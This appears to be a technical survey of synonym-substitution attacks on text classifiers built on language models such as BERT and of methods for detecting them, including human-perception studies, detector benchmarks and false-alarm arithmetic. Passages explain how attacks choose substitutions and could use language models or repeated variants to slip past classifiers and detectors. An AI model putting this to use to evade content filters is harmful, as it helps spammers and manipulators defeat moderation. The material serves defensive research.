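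The attack chooses synonyms in the same way. If a replacement changes the classifier's label for the whole text, the search ends. Otherwise, the attack keeps a replacement that changes the label of its own sentence or, failing that, of the mixture containing that sentence. It assumes that either change brings the whole text closer to a new label. Finally, it restores every original word it can without losing the new label.

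Hiding a classifier's confidences doesn't stop word substitution. An attack that worked without them lowered the accuracy of each of the main classifiers by more than 50 percentage points. It changed about 3% of the words in long film reviews, or fewer than seven words on average, and 10% to 16% in one-line reviews. Hiding the confidences does make the attack more work, because the number of sentence combinations can double with each additional sentence. A review with ten positive sentences has 1,023 combinations in the worst case.

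### Whether the meaning survives

All these results count an attack as successful when the label flips and the edit passes some automatic checks. Passing those checks doesn't mean readers would agree that the text still means the same, and findings on whether they agree depend a good deal on who runs the study.

The inventors of the attacks mostly found that their changes had little effect on how people labelled a text. Jin and colleagues had two people label one-line film reviews, and the labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people's accuracy on long film reviews fell by only 2% after its attack. However, long texts may make an attack look better than it is. Workers in the same study also rated the similarity of two identical texts, and the paper attributes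 its results on long reviews to workers' difficulty telling whether two of them were identical.

Morris and colleagues suspected that the wording of the questions was part of the problem. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were "similar", and two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

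According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's increased the number of errors in the text. Many were errors that people hardly ever make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". The checker flagged "a" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Morris and colleagues showed people a mix of real one-line reviews and TextFooler's versions. Participants could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TextFooler had changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", for instance.

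In the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. They showed original and altered texts to 378 people, who did not know which was which. The table compares their findings with those of each attack's inventors.

| Attack | Labelled correctly, inventors' test | Labelled correctly, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Suspected of alteration, Dyrmishi and colleagues |
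|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 92% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 88% to 93% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 85% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE (replacement only) | 84.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

BAE shows the largest gap. With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to what guessing would give, which suggests that swaps like "good" to "bad" regularly get past BAE's checks. TextFooler does much better on the label, and its result is not significantly different from that for unaltered texts. BAE's texts were still among the least suspicious, so a text can apparently be fluent without being faithful to the original.

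Across all nine attacks, people gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and disagreed with it on the other 28.1%. They also disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points. For roughly one altered text in six, the study's participants would have chosen the correct label before the edit but chose the wrong one after it.

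These results may be a little harsh. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, in which each change stands out more. They also sampled evenly across edit sizes, up to 40% of the words, so heavy edits make up more of the sample than an attacker would produce. Heavier edits raised suspicion and made texts less clear, but they had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label. However, a single changed word can reverse a review's meaning. In one example that Ren and colleagues present as a success, PWWS changed only the rating in a scathing film review, from "1/10" to "7", and the classifier reasonably switched its label to positive.

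### What stricter limits do

Morris and colleagues then tested an attack meant to produce only edits that people would accept. They kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, using human ratings to help choose these values. They also rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds an edit that changes the classifier's label.

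| Texts | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict limits | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| One-line film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Removing it brought success on one-line reviews back up to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it by only one percentage point. Few words have a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 or more, so the attack soon runs out of substitutes to try. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to synonym substitution that preserves meaning and grammar.

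That conclusion holds for this attack, but a similarity threshold rejects good synonyms along with bad ones, and a person choosing words by hand would keep the good ones. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people write the attacks. When told to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural, they fooled the classifier 49% of the time, but raters found that only 58% of the successful edits preserved the sentiment. If that share applied to the 49%, about 28% of attempts would have fooled the classifier while preserving the sentiment. This rough estimate is between two and three times the rate of the strict automatic attack on one-line reviews.

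A low success rate also protects some operators better than others, because it measures the chance of finding a working edit for one given text. At a 10.6% success rate, a person who wants one particular review mislabelled will usually fail. But a spammer who can write 20 different versions of an advertisement needs only one to get through. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.894²⁰, or about 89%.

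### What a detector is left to find

An edit that changes a text's true label, such as replacing "1/10" with "7", does not make the text adversarial, so a detector does no harm by letting it through. Yet detection experiments usually take their texts straight from attacks like TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and count every text that changes the classifier's label as adversarial. A high detection rate in these experiments therefore partly reflects texts that the detector did not need to catch.

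Clumsy edits may be real attacks, but they are easy to spot. In the Dyrmishi study, untrained participants correctly picked out 45% of the changed words in the altered texts they suspected. They thought that 87% of the least clear altered texts came from a computer, but only 26% of the clearest ones. When Morris and colleagues set strict limits on the edits, people's accuracy at telling real from altered reviews dropped from 69.2% to 58.8%. Few attacks survive such limits, but a detector is most likely to miss those that do.

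Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, measured the same trade-off between success and naturalness for attacks that put a fixed phrase in front of any text instead of replacing words. An earlier attack of this type had produced phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes", whose words are so rare that a simple frequency count exposes them. Song and colleagues used a text generator to find more natural phrases, and left out words that express sentiment themselves. Their eight-word phrases reduced a classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%, while the earlier method reduced it to 2.9%. However, people judged 44% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 23% for the earlier method and 83% for real text.

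How natural an attacker's text must sound depends on who reads it. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam, phishing and fake news must eventually convince a person, so an attack that produces gibberish fails. The argument is good for those cases, but it doesn't cover a service that tallies opinions about a film, where possibly no one reads the reviews and one containing "gargantuan character interaction" counts as much as any other. The operator of such a service also faces the crude attacks at their full success rates, though a detector has the best chance of catching those.

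### Language models as attackers and as targets

The attacks above are from 2019 and 2020, but they remain standard tests. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler, BAE and three new attacks against five classifiers of Bangla text, all built on pretrained language models. Two of the new attacks use a language model to rewrite the whole sentence, one by paraphrasing it and the other by translating it into English and back. The third hides the most important words and has a model fill the gaps, much as BAE does. Altered sentences must have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, a threshold meant to limit changes in meaning.

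In Bangla, the older word-substitution attacks were more effective than the new ones, with BAE reaching a success rate of 54.2%. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' finding in English that the attacks that preserve meaning least flip the most labels. If BAE reverses the sentiment of Bangla sentences as often as it did with English ones, a good part of its successes are texts whose label should have changed. Rewriting a whole sentence is also less targeted, because the paraphrasing model doesn't specifically change the words the classifier depends on. MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages, was the most robust of the five models, and the models trained specifically for Bangla were easier to fool.

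Some of the flips were also less dramatic than a success rate suggests. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples of the third attack, the classifier labeled the original sentence positive with only 53% confidence, and changing one word made it neutral with 52%. A classifier that unsure could easily have mislabeled the sentence without an attack.

Attackers can also target large language models, as in *From Insight to Exploit* and LBA. A model that answers in ordinary words may not give the confidences that TextFooler's ranking formula needs, so the attacker must rely on labels instead. Each query also costs more than one to a small classifier.

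Large language models can also help the attacker preserve the text's meaning, which is the harder half of the task. TextFooler and BAE had to rely on a sentence encoder from 2018 to check meaning, and the BAE results show how poorly it worked. Garg and Ramakrishnan noticed this because the version of their attack that scored higher on automatic similarity did worse with human readers. A current language model can reject "bad" as a substitute for "good" and "7" as a substitute for "1/10". An attacker who used one as a filter could probably keep many of the good synonyms that a 0.9 threshold discards, so the success rates of 5% to 14% under strict limits may understate what a careful attacker could achieve against the same classifiers today.

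## How detectors recognise altered text

A detector has to rely on side effects of the attack, such as unusual words or an unusual response from the classifier, because it never has the original text for comparison. Nearly every detector scores the text on one of these side effects and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, and a setting that catches more altered texts also flags more normal ones. Researchers therefore often fix the false alarm rate, usually at 10%, and compare detection rates.

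### Rare words

Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in a classifier's training texts. In long film reviews, a typical word replaced by the PWWS attack had occurred about 1,000 times, and a typical substitute about 80 times.

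Their detector, FGWS, tries to reverse these swaps:

1. It picks out every word whose frequency in the training texts is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words, it collects synonyms from WordNet and close neighbours from the GloVe table. It substitutes the most frequent candidate, provided that this is more common than the word itself.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions and flags the text if the confidence in the predicted label falls by more than a second threshold, γ:

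*F*(*X*, *y*) − *F*(*X*′, *y*) > γ

where *X* is the text as it arrived, *X*′ is the rewritten version, *y* is the label the classifier gave *X*, and *F* is its confidence in that label.

In one example, a classifier labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative, with 56.3% confidence. The FGWS detector, which replaces rare words with common ones, happened to restore both original words. Confidence in the negative label fell to 0.1%, and FGWS uses this kind of drop to detect altered text. Unaltered texts contain rare words too, but replacing them seldom affects the label, and it lowered the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered reviews by at most 2.9 percentage points.

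On long reviews, FGWS caught 76.4% of the texts altered by PWWS and 81.5% of those altered by a genetic attack, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. On one-line reviews, it caught 65.6% and 57.0%, with a false alarm rate of 11.4%. Mozes and colleagues tuned δ on altered reviews, so the method needs some attack samples.

FGWS works less well when the substitutes are common words, as BAE's often are. In a later benchmark, it caught only 62.1% of BAE's texts in long reviews and 34.7% in one-line reviews. An attacker could also choose substitutes as common as the originals, but when Mozes and colleagues tried this, the attacks were much less successful because few candidates remained. FGWS also misses misspellings, because a misspelled word is rare but has no synonyms to replace it with (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, *TextDefense*, 2023).

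### The effect of removing a word

An attack usually changes only a few words, so each change has to have a large effect. Removing one of the changed words may therefore restore the original label. In an unaltered review, several words usually support the label, so removing any one of them doesn't change it.

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, turned this into a score called WDR, for word-level differential reaction. They replace each word in turn with the "unknown" entry and compute

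WDR(*x*ᵢ) = *z*(*y*\*) − max *z*(*y*) over all other labels *y*

where *x*ᵢ is the missing word, *y*\* is the label the classifier gave the complete text, and each *z* is a logit for the text without *x*ᵢ. The score is positive if the label stays the same and negative if it changes.

In one example, a review calls a film "absolutely the worst trash". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive.

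| Word removed | WDR, original review | WDR, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Without "tough", the altered review has a logit of −1.50 for "positive" and 2.14 for "negative", so its score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. The original review keeps its label even without "worst".

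The detector sorts a text's scores and passes them to a second classifier, an ensemble of small decision trees, which classifies the text as altered or unaltered. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 long reviews, half of them altered by PWWS. Without further training, it caught 97.3% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 96.3% of those altered by BAE. An operator therefore needs attack samples to train the detector, but they needn't come from the same attack it later faces.

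Short texts are a problem for this detector too. On one-line reviews, it caught 85.1% of the texts that PWWS had altered, but the published scores imply that it also flagged more than a third of the unaltered ones. The classifier's label for an unaltered ten-word review may depend on a single adjective, much as its label for an altered review depends on the substituted word. The method also needs a lot of computation, because it runs the classifier once for every word.

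TextDefense also removes words one at a time, but it measures how the effects are spread across the text. Shen and colleagues observed that in unaltered texts, either no word matters much or only a few relevant words do, while in altered texts, irrelevant words matter too. The word "absolutely" fits this pattern, since removing it barely changes the original review's margin, from 6.89 to 6.86, but cuts the altered review's margin from 4.02 to 0.79. TextDefense measures the spread of these effects by their entropy and flags texts where it is high. It needs a few altered texts to set the threshold and tests only a sample of the words to save time. Because it doesn't look for synonyms, it can also detect misspellings.

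### Distance from the training texts

Just before a BERT classifier computes its logits, it represents the whole text as a list of 768 numbers, called features. Training texts with the same label form a cluster in the space of these features. An attack moves a text out of its cluster and towards another, but the altered text may not end up among that cluster's genuine members.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, model each cluster as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution:

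density(*z*) ∝ exp(−½ (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

where *z* is the text's feature list, μ is the centre of the cluster, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far the cluster extends in each direction. A text far from the centre gets a low density, especially if it lies in a direction where the cluster is narrow. The detector flags the text if its density under the predicted label is too low.

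Fitting this model directly causes two problems. In some of the 768 dimensions, the training texts have a variance of only about 10⁻¹². The formula divides by that variance, so a tiny error in the estimated centre can produce a very large distance. The training data also contain outliers, which pull the centre away from the bulk of the cluster and make the cluster look wider than it is.

The full method, robust density estimation (RDE), deals with both. It first uses kernel principal component analysis to reduce the features to the 100 dimensions that capture most of the variation. It then fits the Gaussian to the most compact subset of the training texts, by default slightly more than half of them. At a 10% false alarm rate, the plain Gaussian detected 86.3% of long reviews altered by TextFooler, and RDE detected 96.6%. For long reviews altered by PWWS, the rates were 75.7% and 87.8%.

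RDE needs no altered texts and only one run of the classifier, but it needs the classifier's internal features and training texts. Customers of a commercial service usually have neither. On one-line reviews, RDE caught only 66.1% of TextFooler's texts, 54.3% of PWWS's and 48.0% of BAE's. The much simpler FGWS caught 79.9% of PWWS's texts.

A detector can also measure distances to individual training texts. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, measure how far an input is from the nearest training text with the same predicted label. They repeat this with features from several language models, because no single model captures meaning perfectly, and train a second classifier on the distances. This method does not assume that clusters are bell-shaped, but it again requires attack samples.

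### Closeness to the decision boundary

Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the altered text is only just across the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal. A small change can move it back, while most unaltered texts are further from the boundary and keep their labels under the same change.

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, give every text the same push. Their detector, UAPAD, uses a universal perturbation, a single list of numbers that changes the label of most texts when added to their embeddings at full strength. At half strength, it changes the labels of mostly altered texts. The rule is to flag *x* if

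label(*x*) ≠ label(*x* + 0.5δ)

where *x* here stands for the text's embeddings and δ is the universal perturbation.

The operator computes δ once and doesn't need the original training texts. The procedure adjusts the embeddings of unrelated sentences until the classifier labels each with more than 85% confidence. It then uses gradients to find a δ of limited size that raises the classifier's loss on all of them.

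The UAPAD detector runs the classifier twice, but the two runs can happen at the same time. In tests by Gao, Dou and colleagues, processing 1,500 one-line reviews took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for classification alone. UAPAD correctly sorted texts into altered and unaltered 94% to 96% of the time for news stories, but only 81% to 87% for film reviews, depending on the attack and the length of the reviews.

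Unaltered texts can lie close to the boundary too. A classifier may be only 55% confident about a review that praises the acting and complains about the plot, and a small change could flip the review's label. An attacker who knows about this kind of detector can also keep altering a text past the boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

### Disagreement between two models

A text that fools one classifier often doesn't fool another, so the simplest detector that relies on this flags a text when two classifiers label it differently. Dong and colleagues found that this missed too many altered texts. When they used TextBugger to attack one network, between 20.3% and 54.6% of the altered texts also fooled a second network of a different design.

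They therefore also compare the confidences, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + … + *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the first network's confidences in the *k* labels and *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are the second network's. *D* is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they diverge. The detector flags a text if the labels differ or if *D* reaches a threshold ε.

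Their example is a positive one-line review, "an appealingly juvenile trifle that delivers its share of laughs and smiles". A paraphrasing attack turned it into "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile", and both networks labelled the new version negative. A check for disagreement would have let it through. However, the first network's confidences were 0.9656 for "negative" and 0.0344 for "positive", while the second's were 0.6809 and 0.3191. This gives

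*D* = 0.9656 × ln(0.9656/0.6809) + 0.0344 × ln(0.0344/0.3191) ≈ 0.337 − 0.077 = 0.26

Dong and colleagues give the value as 0.2608. The threshold for this dataset was 0.1110, so the detector flagged the review.

Averaged over three datasets and three attacks, the KL test caught 82% of altered texts when the attack targeted one network and 83% when it targeted the other, with false alarm rates of 26% and 21%. Checking only for different labels caught 60% and 65%, with false alarm rates of 12% and 8%. In the worst case, one-line reviews altered by TextFooler, the KL test caught 67% of altered texts and flagged 39% of normal ones.

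The way Dong and colleagues chose the threshold may explain some of these false alarms. They took unaltered texts that the classifier had mislabelled, mixed them with the same number of correctly labelled ones, and looked for the ε that best separated the two groups. The operator doesn't have to collect attack samples, but the threshold is tuned to find likely mistakes of any kind, so an unaltered text that is hard to classify can score as high as an altered one.

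The test also worked when the attack targeted neither of its networks. It detected an average of 89% of the news stories that TextBugger had altered to fool a third network, with a false alarm rate of 23%.

### Words out of place

A substituted word often fits the sentence poorly, as in "hoax battalion leiter" for "fraud squad chief". One measure of this is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to a text's words. But perplexity averages over the whole text, so one odd word in a long review has little effect on it.

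Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a language model that already judges each word separately. Google's ELECTRA learned from ordinary text in which a small network had replaced some of the tokens with plausible alternatives, having hidden about 15% of them. A second network, the discriminator, learned to pick out the replacements. Attackers also replace words with plausible alternatives, so Zhu and colleagues could use the discriminator without any further training. Their detector works in four steps:

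1. The discriminator estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. The detector hides the five most suspicious tokens behind a mask symbol.
3. It runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks and squares the change in confidence for the label of the unmasked text.
4. It flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which means that the confidence changed by more than 0.3.

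The phrase "hoax battalion leiter" comes from a news story about an email scam. The classifier originally labelled the story science and technology, with 97% confidence. After the attack, the label changed to world news, with 54% confidence. Masking the suspicious tokens restored the original label, with 96% confidence. The confidence in world news must therefore have fallen to 4% or less, a drop of at least 0.50. The square of that drop is at least 0.25, well above the threshold. The discriminator had also marked an unaltered word, "chief" in the headline, but masking it did not stop the classifier from recovering the original label.

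Both steps matter because an odd word alone is not evidence of an attack. Unaltered texts also contain unusual names, which the discriminator ranks as suspicious. The label seldom depends on these names, so masking them changes little.

GradMask, an earlier detector, instead masks the words with the largest gradients, which are the words that matter most to the current prediction. In an altered text, these are often the substituted words, but in an unaltered review they are words like "dull" and "superb". Masking several of them removes the evidence for the correct label and causes a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask became less accurate as they masked more words, while RTD-Guard stayed equally accurate or improved. They also found that deleting the suspicious tokens, or replacing them with a language model's suggestions, worked nearly as well as masking them.

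*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes a related approach, in which a language model such as BERT fills in masked words. A model trained on normal text should make an altered text more like normal writing but leave a normal text mostly unchanged, and the detector looks for this difference.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Altered texts | Access needed | Classifier runs per text |
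|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | To tune a threshold | Confidences, word counts from the training texts | 2 |
| WDR | To train a second classifier | Logits | About one per word |
| TextDefense | A few, to set a threshold | Confidences | About one per sampled word |
| RDE | None | Internal features, training texts | 1 |
| UAPAD | None | Embeddings and gradients | 2 |
| KL test | None | Confidences, a second classifier | 1 for each classifier |
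| RTD-Guard | None | Confidences | 2 |

An operator who rents a classifier and receives only confidences can't use RDE or UAPAD. If the operator receives only labels, none of these detectors can be used as designed. Attack samples for training a detector are easy to obtain, since anyone can generate them with public software. A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones, though WDR performed well against several that were not in its training data.

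### Detection rates under standard attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. The altered texts came from four attacks on BERT classifiers: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a version of TextFooler with strict limits on similarity and grammar. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across news stories, long film reviews and Yelp reviews, at a 10% false alarm rate. The last column shows how long each detector took to process 2,444 news stories.

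| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler, strict | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40–70% | 33–66% | 18–24% | 14–31% | 123.1 s |
| Plain Gaussian | 34–87% | 41–76% | 41–82% | 28–92% | 40.6 s |
| FGWS | 82–85% | 88–91% | 62–65% | 64–80% | 78.3 s |
| RDE | 96–97% | 84–90% | 90–93% | 92–99% | 63.9 s |
| GradMask | 95–99% | 91–95% | 91–97% | 96–100% | 168.3 s |
| WDR | 97–98% | 93–95% | 91–97% | 94–100% | 384.1 s |
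| RTD-Guard | 98–99% | 98% | 98–99% | 96–100% | 35.3 s |

RTD-Guard had the highest or joint highest detection rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was long film reviews under the strict attack, where it caught 96.3% and RDE caught 98.7%. It led WDR by only a few percentage points, but WDR took about eleven times as long. Classifying the same stories without a detector took 8.9 seconds, so adding RTD-Guard makes the service about four times slower.

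Runtimes like these depend heavily on how researchers implement and time each method. FGWS was slower than RDE in this comparison, but when Gao, Dou and colleagues measured only time on the graphics processor, FGWS took 5.58 seconds for 1,500 long reviews and RDE took 102.3 seconds.

People find the strict attack's edits hard to spot, and the perplexity and rare-word methods miss many of them, but the best detectors catch nearly all of them. A likely reason is that the attack rarely succeeds, and does so mainly when the classifier was already unsure. Texts whose labels flip after such small changes probably lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the wrong label is easy to undo even if the wording is natural.

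### Combining traces and asking a language model

Detectors can also look for several traces at once. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, collected 1.5 million successful attacks from 12 methods, including several that misspell words. Their detector combines the probabilities a language model gives each word, the classifier's internal responses, and surface features such as punctuation. It distinguished altered from unaltered texts with 84% to 97% accuracy when half were altered, and with 83% to 91% when the attacks targeted a classifier it had not encountered in training.

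It could also name the attack, or recognise that there was none, 45% to 71% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing among the 12 possible answers. Unlike a simple flag, the attack's name could help a platform link accounts, because many accounts posting texts altered by the same method may belong to one campaign. The idea depends on attackers using public software, as Xie and colleagues assume many will.

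A simpler option is to ask a large language model whether a text has been altered. *UniGuardian* (2025) included this as a baseline in tests covering several kinds of attack. The baseline's scores ranged from little better than chance to about 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the tests provide little evidence about synonym swaps, because the adversarial texts contained added tags. For example, one favourable review had "#Disappointed" at the end, which might also make a human reader hesitate.

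A current model would probably detect "hoax battalion leiter" easily. It might do less well with a fluent substitute, because the wording shows no sign of the change and the model has no information about how the classifier responds. An operator who can run a large model on every text could also have it assign the label directly, and then has less need for a detector.

### What the benchmark leaves out

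RTD-Guard's detection rates of 96% to 100% are for fairly long texts. Zhu and colleagues left out the benchmark's one-line reviews, which have a median length of 16 words and on which RDE did much worse. Masking five tokens in a text that short would remove up to a third of it, so false alarms could be more common. They also left out misspellings, arguing that a spelling checker often filters them. They tested only English, and RTD-Guard needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text.

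Yoo and colleagues also excluded failed attacks, keeping only altered texts that had flipped the label. A real attacker also submits some that don't. These cause no classification error, so a spam filter may not need to detect them, but a service that tallies opinions might if it wants to exclude every manipulated review, whatever its label.

Failed attacks are harder to detect because the classifier still labels the text correctly, and that label may not be fragile. When Gao, Dou and colleagues included failed attacks, UAPAD's accuracy against TextFooler fell from 95.8% to 88.6% on news stories and from 84.1% to 78.3% on long film reviews. RDE's performance dropped sharply for BAE and the strict attack, which fail often. Some failed attacks leave the text nearly identical to the original, so no detector could reliably tell the two apart.

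All four attacks were also designed to fool a classifier that had no detector. Adaptive attacks, such as those in *RedHerring Attack* (2025), are a harder test because they take the detector into account.

The main comparison uses roughly equal numbers of altered and normal texts, but most services receive far more normal ones. Yoo and colleagues also tested RDE on a set of mostly normal reviews. It still caught 98.8% of the altered reviews, but judging by the scores they report, its precision, the share of flagged texts that were altered, fell from about 91% to about 59%.

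## False alarms and the cost of rejecting inputs

Benchmarks usually set the false alarm rate at 10%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as low. At that rate, a service that rejects every flagged text turns away one in ten texts from honest writers, even if nobody ever attacks it, because the false alarm rate depends only on normal texts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the service stops, and therefore on how common attacks are.

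### From the false alarm rate to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Altered texts that the detector flags make up a share *b* × *d* of everything that arrives, and normal texts that it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

RTD-Guard, the detector by Zhu and colleagues, caught 98.5% of the long film reviews that TextFooler had altered, at a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose a service receives 100,000 long film reviews and TextFooler has altered 1% of them. The detector would catch 985 of the 1,000 altered reviews, but it would also flag 9,900 of the 99,000 normal ones. Only 985 of the 10,885 flagged reviews would be altered, a precision of 9%, so a service that rejected every flagged review would reject about ten normal reviews for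 each altered one.

A better detection rate would hardly change this. If the detector caught all 1,000 altered reviews, its precision would still be 9%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten. As a rule of thumb, when a detector catches nearly every altered input, half of its flags are correct if its false alarm rate equals the share of inputs that are altered.

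The table shows the precision for a detection rate of 98.5%.

| Share of texts that are altered | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The two right-hand columns are optimistic because a stricter threshold flags fewer normal texts but also misses more altered ones. Zhu and colleagues report detection rates only at a 10% false-alarm rate.

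Benchmarks that use equal numbers of altered and normal texts correspond to the top row. On mostly normal reviews, the precision of RDE, the detector by Yoo and colleagues, fell to about 59%. It fell further on news stories, where the strict version of TextFooler succeeded only about 5% of the time and so produced even fewer altered texts. RDE still caught 96.6% of the altered stories, but the published scores imply a precision of about 31%, so more than two thirds of the stories it flagged were normal.

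The 1% in the worked case is an assumption. Detection studies create their own altered texts, so they don't measure how many a real service receives. The share also changes over time. It would rise during a spam campaign, and a much larger part of the texts flagged by the same detector at the same threshold would then be real attacks.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems, which search a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in, had this problem much earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site whose machines write a million log entries a day. If there were two break-in attempts a day and each left traces in ten entries, only 0.002% of the entries would contain traces of an attempt.

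Axelsson then treated every ten entries as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises one false alarm a day. Two thirds of its alarms are correct if it catches both break-ins, and 58% are correct if it catches only 70% of break-ins. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct, even if it never misses a break-in.

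Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do, and recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the expected number of attacks, not with the number of normal events. The stricter of the two detectors above raises one false alarm for every two attacks. The film review detector in the worked case raises about ten for every attack, twenty times as many.

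In intrusion detection, alarms go to a security officer, who may stop believing them. No one had studied this for computer intrusions, so Axelsson drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. A service that rejects texts automatically has no operator to lose faith in it, but it also has nobody to notice when most of its rejections are mistakes that block honest writers' texts.

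### False alarm rates on unaltered text

To hold the false alarm rate at 10%, an operator has to tune the threshold on texts similar to those the service will receive. *RedHerring Attack* ran three detectors without fixing the rate this way and reported how often each passed unaltered texts. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the false alarm rates. The ranges cover three or four classifiers for each kind of text.

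| Unaltered texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 11–15% | 12–20% | 10–15% |
| Long film reviews | 9–20% | 8–14% | 13–31% |
| One-line film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 23–45% | 9–24% | 17–31% |
| One-line film reviews (SST-2) | 26–43% | 9–51% | 16–43% |

The highest false-alarm rate, 51%, is weak evidence about FGWS because the classifier used in that test labelled only 55.7% of the unaltered reviews correctly. Detectors can still raise many false alarms when the classifier is accurate. WDR and UAPAD each wrongly flagged about 43% of the SST-2 reviews when paired with a classifier that was 92.7% accurate.

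The WDR detector's worst result was on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where it flagged 45% of the unaltered ones. On an equal mix of altered and unaltered reviews, it was right 55.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Dong and colleagues report "false positive rates" of 26% and 21% for their KL test, which compares the confidences of two classifiers. These are not false alarm rates in the usual sense. They define the term as the share of flagged texts that are normal, measured on equal numbers of altered and normal texts. If *s* is that share, the false alarm rate is

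*f* = *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

With 100 altered and 100 normal texts, a detection rate of 82% means 82 correct flags. These are 74% of all flags, so about 111 texts are flagged, 29 of them normal. The false alarm rate is therefore about 29%. The same calculation gives 22% for the other network, which has a detection rate of 83%, and 43% in the worst case, one-line reviews that TextFooler had altered.

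The conversion also changes how the KL test compares with the simpler check of whether two classifiers assign different labels. When the attack targeted the first network, the simpler check caught only 60% of altered texts, but it flagged only about 8% of normal ones. If 1% of incoming texts are altered, the simpler check has a precision of about 7%, compared with about 3% for the KL test. The KL test catches more attacks, but a service that rejects flagged texts would also turn away many more honest users. Dong and colleagues find the extra false alarms acceptable partly because they intend to repair flagged texts rather than reject them.

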